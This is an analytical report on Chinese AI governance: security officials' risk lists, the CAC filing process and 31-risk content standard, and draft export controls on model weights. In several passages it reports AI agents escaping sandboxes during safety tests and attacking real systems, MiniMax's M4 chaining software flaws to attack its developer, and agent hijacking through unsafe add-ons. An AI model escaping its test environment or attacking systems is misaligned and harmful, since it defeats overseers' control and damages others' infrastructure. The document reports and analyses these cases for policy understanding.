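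Chen is complaining about access, much like the Chinese scholars who worry about dependence on American models. "Ecosystem" is a broad term, so he may also mean the proprietary software that ties developers to American chips. Elsewhere in the article he calls AI an "international public good" and wants it to help the Global South close the "intelligence gap". Martin thinks this presents China as an open alternative to a Western monopoly.

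This supports Chinese companies that publish weights only indirectly, because Chen objects to closure as a way of holding back other countries' technology. He could presumably describe a Chinese ban on publishing a dangerous model as an ordinary security measure, though foreign governments would soon cite his own words against him.

In discussing the six risks, Chen criticises open source once, in the passage on espionage and leaks. Chen writes that "lobster" and similar open-source tools have structural problems: outsiders can take remote control of a device's management permissions, and users' sensitive information can leak. "Lobster" is the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an agent program that became very popular in early 2026. An agent program connects a language model to a computer so that the model can open files, run commands and use other software without a person carrying out each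 step.

These faults come mainly from the permissions users give the program. A closed model with the same permissions would expose the same files. So the passage is not a warning about open weights, although an official who wanted to restrict open-source software in general could quote it.

The descriptions of the six risks do not mention Chinese developers publishing weights, either as a danger or as a benefit, so they do not show whether the MSS would allow the next Kimi or DeepSeek model to go online.

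### The warning about relay services

The rest of the passage on leaks is about data leaving China. Chen writes that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to crawl websites, mine data and build profiles, and so collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chen adds that Chinese users make this worse when they put sensitive material into foreign AI products.

The MSS had already warned about relay services, which resell access to foreign models, in a notice published on its WeChat account on 8 June 2026. Ben Jiang (2026) reports in the *South China Morning Post* article *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that neither Claude nor OpenAI's GPT series is officially available to users in mainland China, but many Chinese developers want American models because they are better at coding. A relay service offers them many models, foreign and domestic,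 through a single interface.

A developer sends a request to the relay's server, the relay forwards it to the American company, and the answer comes back the same way. The operator can read and store everything that passes through, which may include a company's source code. The ministry said that some operators lacked proper qualifications, had weak security controls and stored user data without adequate encryption, so others could steal or buy it. It also objected to unauthorised transfers of data across the border.

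The ministry accepted that relays were convenient and cheap and that some operators were legitimate. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms and protect their users' data, but did not tell them to avoid relays altogether.

Chinese open models reduce this problem because a company can run the weights on its own servers without sending anything to a relay or to the United States. This gives the MSS a reason of its own to tolerate open weights, at least for users inside China. However, a developer that publishes weights on the open internet cannot limit them to those users.

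### What Chen wants the state to do

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's proposals. He wants government departments to coordinate more closely and strengthen security reviews, and he proposes a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also calls for more research on where AI is heading and on its basic technologies, including chips and software. He wants faster progress on specific laws for AI research, development, application and oversight.

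Much of this carries out earlier instructions. According to the commentary in the CAC's journal, Xi asked at a Politburo study session in January for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to deal with loss of control, ethical failures and abuse of data. A Central Committee plenum in 2024 had already called for a supervision system for AI safety. China Daily does not report who would run Chen's platform. This could matter because the CAC already reviews AI services, while running the platform would give the MSS a regular place in AI oversight. In 2020, the ministry's previous head argued for a similar place in economic planning.

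The reviews and the new laws could affect publishers of weights most, because a law on research and development could apply to a model well before any public launch. But in China Daily's account, Chen does not say what the stronger reviews should cover. He also opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and wants to promote "the open sharing of achievements". That last phrase is the closest he comes in the article to discussing the release of models, and "achievements" could mean research papers as easily as weights.

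China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, left out the "closed-source ecosystems", the "lobster" tools and the names of the two American models. Its version omits every passage in the six risks that touches on open and closed AI.

### The CAC's five risks

Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, presented its list of five kinds of current AI security risk at the press conference on 1 September. The Chinese news site Jiemian (界面) published the list in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). A deputy bureau head carries less political weight than a minister, but the CAC licenses AI services, so the concerns its officials raise can become demands on companies more quickly.

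Wang started with flaws in the technology. Deep learning is complex and hard to explain, a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer, and biased data can make a model discriminate. These flaws limit the use of AI where safety requirements are high and there is little room for error.

Like Chen, she then discussed the skill of the most capable models at finding flaws in software. Wang said that these models had upset traditional defence, which relies on patching known holes and following fixed rules. She also warned of "extreme" loss of control, in the narrow sense of AI escaping human direction, which is not among Chen's six risks. She said that several technology giants had recently reported that their models had gone out of control. During safety tests, agents had left their sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, and attacked real systems outside. Wang named no company,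 but the description fits the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Wang also singled out OpenClaw. She said AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and the danger was shifting from harmful content to harmful actions. Attackers who take over an agent with system-level permissions can use it to enter a network or spy. Many of the "skills", small add-ons that extend what an agent can do, were also unsafe. Wang objected to OpenClaw's permissions and did not describe it as open source.

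Her remarks on misuse covered illegal and misleading content, biology and genetics research that could cross ethical lines once AI makes these fields easier to enter, and falling demand for traditional labour. It is a little surprising that the CAC, the country's main internet censor, placed harmful content fourth, while the spy chief put political rumours first. Perhaps the CAC thinks it already has content under control. The order may also reflect the audience, since Wang was introducing a week of public events on cybersecurity.

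The last of the five was "technological hegemony". Wang accused certain countries of using export controls to build barriers in the supply chain, fabricating test reports about large models to smear other countries' technology, and using their advantage in training data to spread their values. She did not identify the reports. Zhang Huibin hopes that Chinese open models will carry rules abroad, but Wang presents the same process as a threat when the models are foreign.

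Wang did not distinguish between open and closed models. Her worries about hacking and biology would apply especially to a model that anyone can download, but she did not say so.

### Loss of control and the journal's American examples

Soon afterwards, on 17 September, China News Service reported in a headline that the MSS had disclosed details of AI that "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum". The ministry had therefore begun to warn the public about what AI systems might do, as well as about the people who use them.

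Two days earlier, the CAC's journal had published its commentary on China's cybersecurity work, which opens with two recent incidents. The first is the break-in at Hugging Face, where the commentary presents OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed American model, as the intruder and GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, as the rescuer. In the second, OpenAI slowed some of its work in August on Astra, another closed model, because it might have crossed a "critical" safety threshold in internal tests.

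The article also quotes Xi's 2016 remark that cybersecurity is "open, not closed". Xi was speaking about cybersecurity in general, years before the debate over open-weight language models, so the remark is not a policy on weights. The article's choice of examples is better evidence of the CAC's position, because the CAC would be unlikely to praise an open model in its own journal if it were preparing the public for a broad ban on them. The CAC could still restrict a much stronger model later.

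### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the regulator's most systematic treatment of AI risk, and its emphasis on powerful systems has grown since the first version in 2024. That version put innovation first, while the second, from September 2025, covered catastrophic risks. The version of 14 September 2026 focuses on autonomous agents and embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot. According to Martin, it identifies loss of control as a core risk.

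The shift came after agents spread to ordinary users in early 2026 and the summer's break-ins showed what they could do. It also followed a July speech in which Xi asked for AI to remain always under human control, which gave officials their wording. Two days after the speech, a Xinhua commentary warned of AI that escapes control and harms human welfare, but insisted that making AI trustworthy did not mean shackling it. It compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The commentary also quoted the conference chair's statement, which proposed to "explore" categorised and tiered management, so the idea of stricter rules for some AI was still at an early stage in official statements.

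All three versions are non-binding guidance. The framework may still influence what reviewers ask for, and it shows developers which concerns are growing. Concern about loss of control could become especially important for open weights, because officials would find it hard to defend the publication of a model they believed might act against its operators.

### The party leadership and the police

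In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, the Politburo reviewed the National Security Strategy for 2021–25. According to the CAC's journal, the meeting called for faster progress in governing AI security, alongside biological, network and data security. This shows that the party leadership regarded AI as a security matter early on, but the call is too general to show whether it favoured releasing model weights.

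The Ministry of Public Security has more practical duties. Chinese regulations make the police, the CAC, the departments in charge of each sector and the operators jointly responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The police also pursue insiders who steal and sell personal data from fields such as finance, healthcare and education. If someone used a downloaded model to break into a Chinese power company, the police would help respond. But these powers apply mainly after harm has begun, and they give the police no obvious way to stop a developer from uploading a model.

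### Which body fears what

The lists from Chen and Wang cover much of the same ground, with some telling differences.

| Subject | Chen Yixin, MSS | Wang Lihong, CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Political rumours and harmful content | First risk | Part of the fourth risk, misuse |
| Models that find software flaws | Names two American models | "Some frontier models", unnamed |
| AI escaping human control | Not among the six risks | "Extreme" risk, after recent incidents |
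| Agent tools such as OpenClaw | Leaks and remote control; calls the tools open source | Hijacking and spying; does not call them open source |
| Foreign barriers | Technology controls, closed-source ecosystems | Export controls, false test reports, foreign values |
| Warfare | Sixth risk | Not among the five risks |
| Chinese developers publishing weights | Not among the six risks | Not among the five risks |

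Both bodies are concerned about foreign models, but for different reasons. Chen worries that foreign states and organisations will use AI to break into Chinese systems, and that Chinese users will reveal secrets when they use foreign products. Wang worries more about the values in the training data and unfair treatment of Chinese models abroad.

The MSS worries more about leaks than the cyberspace regulator does, but Chen writes about leaks of data, trade secrets and personal information. He does not object to Chinese companies giving away valuable technology when they publish a model, although one might expect a ministry that protects trade secrets to raise the issue. Concern about Chinese AI technology itself leaving the country is clearer in the commerce ministry's export controls.

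Both officials describe harms that an open Chinese model could make easier to cause, above all automated hacking, but neither lists the misuse of Chinese model weights as a separate danger.

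## What must a developer clear before launching a model inside China?

The test a developer must pass before launching a chatbot in China is mostly about what the chatbot writes, although CAC officials now warn about AI that hacks software or escapes its operators. The developer checks the model against a list of 31 risks, submits the results and waits for a filing number. A developer that only uploads model weights and offers no service to the Chinese public can probably skip this process.

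China has no single AI law. The law firm DLA Piper's survey *AI Laws of the World* (2026) instead lists regulations and standards for particular technologies and services. The most important for launching a model is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023.

### From self-assessment to filing number

Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The phrase comes from older internet rules. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's guide by Li and Xu for organisations that deploy DeepSeek, quotes these rules at length. The phrase covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs, plus any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise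 people for particular activities. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot would have trouble arguing that its service is not covered.

Guangzhou's city government explains the paperwork in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to the three procedures a company may meet.

| Procedure | Who uses it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Companies that offer algorithm-driven internet services to users in China | Submits a letter of commitment, a statement on its safety responsibilities, a self-assessment of the algorithm and a text for publication |
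| Model filing (大模型备案) | Companies that launch a generative AI service of their own | Applies to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the file up to the national CAC |
| Registration (登记) | Companies that build a public service on a model someone else has already filed | Registers the service with the cyberspace authorities |

The algorithm filing comes from the rules on recommendation algorithms, which predate the chatbots. A provider has ten working days from the start of the service to complete it, so on its own it would not delay a launch. The model filing does, because a company needs it before going online. The model filing is based on the safety assessment, which covers the training data, the list of banned keywords, the test questions and the model's answers.

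The developer does most of the testing itself. It writes the questions, runs the model on them and checks samples of the answers. Regulators and outside evaluators can repeat the tests using the same national standard. Hogue-Spears writes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that regulators also collect details of training data, algorithms and safety controls during inspections.

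A company that fails does not get a number and may not open the service to the public. Presumably it can fix the model and try again. The Measures do not stop it from using the model in-house. The formal penalties are mild. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, notes that the agencies dropped the fines proposed in their April 2023 draft. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials normally ask for corrections first, and order a suspension if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

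In practice, a company without a filing risks more than the Measures suggest. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the CAC may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, especially services with many users or illegal content, and app stores have to check compliance before they list a service. The founder of one service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornography that its AI generated. According to Xie and Zhao's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, a leading app store had already removed nearly 100 ChatGPT apps in 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, telling the developers that they lacked the necessary licences.

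Many companies do pass. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the Measures came into force, and Hogue-Spears counts 346 filed services by April 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China AI Regulation Quick Reference Card* (2026), a vendor's summary and a weaker source, puts the total at 796 by May 2026. The CAC publishes the numbers of services that have passed, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how many have failed.

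### The 31 risks

The test is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction links it directly to filing, registration and testing, so a developer that ignored it would be taking a large risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

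It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024. According to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the older document was also meant to guide service providers through their safety assessments. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 2024 version already has the same basic tools: a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a bank of questions on refusals.

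The developer's main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for every listed risk.

| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
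| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, damage to health | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can choose the topics of the other 870. Core values and discrimination account for 850 of the 1,130, about three-quarters. Both groups closely follow Article 4 of the Measures, which lists the content that providers must not generate.

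Strictly political content makes up a smaller share than the label "socialist core values" suggests. Three of the eight types in that group are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to stability. Together they require 150 questions. Developers in many countries would also test for terrorism, ethnic hatred and discrimination, though probably with different ideas of what counts.

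A model must also answer some political questions, because a cautious chatbot could otherwise pass by declining to discuss anything sensitive. The developer therefore needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank must cover 13 topics, nine of which concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The chatbot must therefore be willing to discuss China's political system without producing any of the forbidden content.

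The training data must also pass checks. A developer may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of them must be clean. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean. The developer must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it every week.

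### How a model passes or fails

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot. It draws the smallest samples allowed, and the model passes on the third attempt. The scores are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from the standard.

| Test | Pass mark | First attempt | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, checked by people | At least 900 clean | 938 | 931 | 935 |
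| 1,000 answers, checked by software | At least 900 clean | 919 | 912 | 915 |
| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 refused | 288 | 284 | 286 |
| 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 refused | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| Result | All four needed | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version of the model fails because it refuses 19 harmless questions, or 6.3 percent. The company retrains it to refuse less often, but the second version refuses only 284 of the 300 questions it should refuse. That is 94.7 percent, one question short of the required 95 percent. The third version passes, although human reviewers find forbidden content in 65 of its 1,000 answers.

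The 90 percent mark applies to all the risks together, so it is a weak check on any one of them. If a risk has the minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. The model could answer all ten badly and lose only one percentage point. This may be tolerable for lapses in business ethics, but it would not be for instructions on making a pathogen.

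The content pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so the developer has to train the model to avoid bad answers and cannot rely on a filter to catch them before they reach the user. If the developer later publishes the same weights, the effects of that training remain in them, which is probably one reason the answers of Chinese open models stay within official political limits.

### Hacking, biology and loss of control

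The 31 risks do not include the ability to carry out a cyberattack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. A tester could classify a request for malware under "endangering national security", or a request for a dangerous recipe under harm to someone's health, but the result would show only whether the model gave a forbidden answer. To measure capability, a tester would set the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it got.

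The standard does have technical security requirements. Developers must check the model for backdoors, monitor its inputs for attempts to manipulate it, and separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers. These requirements protect the developer's system against attackers but barely cover what the model could do to other people's systems.

Some companies run their own capability tests. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax found that its new M4 model could chain software flaws together, break out of its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. The standard would not have required MiniMax to test for these capabilities.

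The omission fits the rule-makers' priorities. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026, after informal talks between Chinese and American experts, that the Chinese side still focused mainly on practical matters such as model filing, content compliance, copyright and American chip restrictions. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said that the government "does not seem to monitor model releases for cyber or bio capabilities". Officials may run tests they do not announce.

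### Does publishing weights count as a service?

As worded, the Measures do not cover publishing weights without offering a service to the Chinese public. Article 2 of the official Chinese text applies them to the use of generative AI to provide content-generating services "to the public within the territory" of China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or apply the technology without offering such a service.

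The filing duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever runs the model for the Chinese public, and not on a developer who only releases the weights. The Measures do not apply if all the users are abroad. "Within the territory" means the mainland, so even a service for Hong Kong alone should be exempt.

The drafting history supports this reading. The April 2023 draft applied to anyone "researching, developing or using" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public. The final version dropped research and development from that sentence and added the exemption. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), also from Han Kun, write in *平衡与发展* that this greatly reduced the compliance burden at the development stage and reassured companies that wanted AI for internal work. They read the phrase about the domestic public as the key limit on the scope. However, they are discussing research and in-house tools, so applying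 the same logic to a public download goes further than they do.

The national standard also appears not to cover the release of open weights. It defines a provider as someone who offers the service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A chatbot is an interactive interface and an API is a programmable one. A download is neither, although "etc." could be read to include it. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, keep the keyword list up to date and collect safety logs. A publisher of open weights could not do any of this for copies that other people hold.

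However, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the 2023 rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and similar generated media, divide responsibility between service providers, users and "technical supporters". A regulator might try to treat the publisher of a model as a technical supporter of every Chinese service built on it. That argument would be weak if nobody in China offered such a service, but stronger if half the country's start-ups were using the model.

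Chinese academics are still discussing what the law on open weights should be. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, a 2026 article in a Chinese university journal, proposes combining legal regulation, infrastructure and community governance into an open-weight system "with Chinese characteristics". It also criticises the licences for open models as departing from the spirit of traditional open source. The proposal suggests that the 2023 Measures do not already provide such a system.

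The exemption has limited effect for most large developers, because they also run a chatbot or an API in China and need clearance for that service. The Measures applied when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted product but, on the reading above, required nothing more when the company uploaded the weights.

Chinese organisations that download a model may have their own duties. Li and Xu mention that provincial government portals connected to DeepSeek and that Zhejiang University runs it on its own machines. A portal open to every resident may well need to register or file. A university assistant for staff and students looks more like internal use, if the public cannot log in.

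None of this gives a developer a right to publish. Export controls are a separate question, and the state can also tell a company to stop. Webster has no doubt that it could prevent a release "through legal or other means". According to ChinaTalk, developers frequently talk to regulators informally and would probably mention a dangerous capability before release for fear of a crackdown afterwards. In the notes to a ChinaTalk podcast with Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu, releasing a frontier model without warning officials is described as "very bold and self-destructive behavior". A company can therefore feel that it has to consult officials even when it is legally free to upload its weights.

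### What changed in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a clause on AI that promises state support for research and computing power and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, another law firm's guide, describes the law as setting an "orientation" that balances development and security. The clause requires no testing or filing. It could still matter, because the 2023 Measures cite the Cybersecurity Law as a legal basis, and officials who wanted to add capability testing could now point to an explicit mention of AI risk in a national law.

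In July the industry ministry began work on a new safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. These six dimensions do not include hacking or biology. Testers will look for hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The benchmark has 31 specific risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard, and the research centre in charge helped draft that standard. The benchmark therefore looks like a more rigorous way to test for the same things.

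New rules on AI ethics, agents and AI that imitates people came the same month. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees them as part of a move from broad principles to more detailed, risk-based requirements. According to Chambers, companion chatbots must now undergo a security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users. A very capable model with few users would not reach that user threshold. The CAC's governance framework lists loss of control as a risk, but the framework is not binding.

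By early December 2026 the state had not published a rule requiring developers to test for frontier capabilities before release. Hogue-Spears argues that one would be easy to add because extending the assessment from content to capability "requires no new legal theory". Regulators would write new standards, ask developers to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, tighten the checks after retraining, and attach access conditions to the registration.

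This is convincing for hosted services, because the CAC already has the forms, the provincial offices and the companies' cooperation. The CAC would need a different kind of pass mark, though, since a model that fails only the ten questions on cyberattacks would still score 99 percent. Open weights are harder to cover, because a capability test attached to the filing would not reach a developer that publishes a model but offers no service in China. To reach such developers, the agencies would also have to rewrite the sentence on scope, which they deliberately narrowed in 2023.

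## How do China's export rules treat model weights?

A developer that only uploads model weights probably doesn't have to file with the CAC, but since 16 October 2026 it may have to notify the commerce ministry before uploading them. On that day the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue. The additions are still a draft, but the ministries also issued an order, already binding, that requires companies to register certain transfers of those technologies until the new catalogue takes effect.

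Under the draft, a company could still publish a very powerful model. It would need a licence for the largest and highest-ranked models, but MOFCOM says it will grant the licence automatically when the company is open-sourcing the technology. The ministries would ban exports of models of any size trained on the most sensitive state data.

### How the catalogue works

China has used the catalogue, which has two lists, to control technology exports since 2001. According to CSET, which translated the July 2025 version, nobody may export the technologies on the first list, and those on the second, much longer list are subject to "restrictions" that the catalogue does not spell out. In practice, exporters need a licence for technologies on the second list. According to MOFCOM's explanation of the 2025 revision, companies may freely export any technology on neither list, but they have to register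 the contract.

The catalogue covers technology, such as designs and production methods, but generally not the goods that companies make with it. A Chinese firm could sell finished chips abroad but might need a licence to sell the design. Model weights are hard to classify this way because they are the product of training but also the technology that anyone who downloads them receives.

In a question-and-answer text published with the draft (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said the core question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside. If a customer in Jakarta sends questions to a model on a server in Hangzhou, only the answers leave China, but the technology also leaves if the customer receives the weights.

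### From the Manus order to the October draft

The state had blocked one transfer of AI technology months before it published the draft. Manus, a start-up founded in China, drew wide attention in spring 2025 with an AI agent and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus. The price was 2 to 2.5 billion dollars, and several Chinese ministries stepped in within two weeks, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article on the draft in the magazine *South Reviews*. In April 2026 the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

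In the Manus case, the NDRC used its power over foreign investment rather than the export catalogue. An investment review requires an investor, so it can stop a foreign company from buying a Chinese laboratory but cannot stop the laboratory from publishing its weights. The review also came only after Manus had moved to Singapore. Rong thinks the affair did much to push the state towards fixed rules on AI exports, which is plausible. If the catalogue had listed Manus's technology in 2025, MOFCOM would have had grounds to intervene when the technology moved, before any buyer appeared.

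The United States was also restricting its own models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Reuters reported this in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). By early July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. The American order restricted access to a hosted service, which the Chinese draft does not restrict.

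On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had held closed meetings over the previous month with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The report cited three people familiar with the talks. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended. Two of the sources said the participants had discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. One said officials had talked about making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would come into force. Neither body responded to Reuters.

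On 21 July, four days after Xi had called on other countries to encourage open source, the *Financial Times* reported that MOFCOM was consulting AI and chip companies on tighter export controls covering advanced models, training data and chip designs. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarizes the report. Trivium titled its note on the news *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), which fairly described the evidence at that point. Both newspaper stories described options under discussion, and there was no official text to check them against.

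Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, later confirmed in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that the ministries began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the firm Dacheng, said officials kept adjusting the technical details of some AI entries as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The meetings Reuters described were probably part of this process. The companies may have helped win the lenient treatment of open source, though Yuyuan Tantian does not say which concerns the ministries accepted.

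The ministries published the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) and invited comments until 15 November. They do not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December. The previous large revision took about a year, from a draft at the end of 2022 to a final text on 21 December 2023. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024), of the law firm Han Kun, say the ministries cut that draft further after the consultation and narrowed some entries on advanced technology. The thresholds below may therefore change.

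### Which models the draft would ban or restrict

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table, based on MOFCOM's answers and Rong's account of the announcement's technical annex, lists those most relevant to the release of models.

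| Technology | Test | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
| Large models | Trained on China's "important data" | Licence |
| Core technology of large models | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing; at least 2 trillion parameters; capability in the global top ten | Licence |
| AI agents | High performance, and used only or mainly in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
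| AI agents | High performance, other uses | Licence |
| Generating and mutating malicious code with AI | The purpose of the technology | Ban |
| Finding software flaws with the help of AI | The purpose of the technology | Licence |

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, key aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. "Important data" is a wider and less sensitive legal category. Training on such data raises a concern because a model can memorise parts of it, and someone who has the weights can try to extract them. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that the data test applies whatever the number of parameters. The ban would cover a small model that a ministry had trained on core data, but not a giant one trained on public web pages.

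In the draft, "core" and "important" describe the data a model was trained on, not the quality of the model. English coverage can obscure this. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a researcher at an industry portal explains that "core large models" are on the prohibited list and "important large models" on the restricted one, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that China is banning exports of its best models.

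A model's capability can only trigger a licence requirement, and meeting any one of the three tests is enough. The first measures the computation used to train the model, and the second counts its parameters. A developer with efficient methods could stay below both limits and still have one of the best models in the world, but it would need a licence under the third test, which is based on the model's ranking. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is under the parameter limit at 1.6 trillion but in the top ten by Rong's reckoning. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters.

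Developers will probably find the ranking test the hardest to apply. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) highlights the test, but the draft does not specify which rankings count. Reuters, cited in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), reported that the assessments may concern performance, use or efficiency. A cheap and popular model might therefore need a licence because many people use it, even if several others are more capable. A model could also drop out of the top ten only because competitors release better ones.

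None of the three tests requires a developer to check whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. The draft covers hacking in the separate entries on malicious code and software flaws, which seem to be aimed at specialised tools. But a general-purpose model can also write malicious code and find software flaws. In MiniMax's own tests, its M4 model chained flaws together to attack the company's systems. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited malicious-code technology, they could ban its export altogether. MOFCOM's published answers don't cover how a general-purpose model would be classified.

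The ministries propose detailed performance thresholds for agents. According to Rong, one covers planning technology that can split a job into a chain of at least 20 smaller tasks with 80 percent accuracy and carry out those tasks with 90 percent success. Another covers agents that choose among 200 or more outside tools. Rong expects these thresholds to apply to agent software from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer it abroad. A publisher could therefore be able to release a model's weights quickly but face separate questions about the agent software around them.

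### Does the first upload count as an export?

Reporting on the draft seems inconsistent about open source. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft excludes technologies already in the public domain through open-source releases. But it also reports that exports of open-source AI technology could qualify for automatic licensing, which a technology outside the controls should not need.

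The Chinese text of the announcement excludes technology that has *already* (已) entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or other means. MOFCOM's answers list situations in which a technology export qualifies for "automatic licences and other facilitation measures", and the first is the open-sourcing of AI technology. Open-sourcing AI technology that is not yet public therefore falls under the licence measures, not the exclusion.

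Suppose a company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, which is over the limit, and uploads the previously unreleased weights to a public hub. The upload is the export, and under the draft the company would need an automatic licence for it. If a firm in Brazil then downloads the file and a Chinese consultant sends a copy to a client in Dubai, neither needs a Chinese export licence, because the weights are already public.

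The first upload of unpublished weights appears to count as an export if the model meets one of the tests for restriction. A smaller, lower-ranked model trained on ordinary data could be exported freely. The choice between an American hub and a Chinese one probably does not matter, because MOFCOM lists open-sourcing itself as a kind of export and foreigners can also download from a public Chinese site.

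Publishing the weights of one version of a model does not make the next version public, and it does not reveal the training code or data preparation methods. A seller could not rely on the exclusion for public technology to sell these to a foreign company just because the weights were already online. The same presumably applies to a private version that the developer has retrained for one customer.

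An automatic licence should be quick. MOFCOM describes the process as *jibao jichu* (即报即出), roughly meaning that the technology can leave as soon as the exporter reports it, although the spokesperson qualified this with "basically". The procedure would still give the ministry formal notice, which it has lacked, before a developer irreversibly releases weights. An official worried by a notification could call the company before the upload. The ministry could also later remove open-sourcing from the list of automatic cases, and it would already have the forms and staff for a stricter review.

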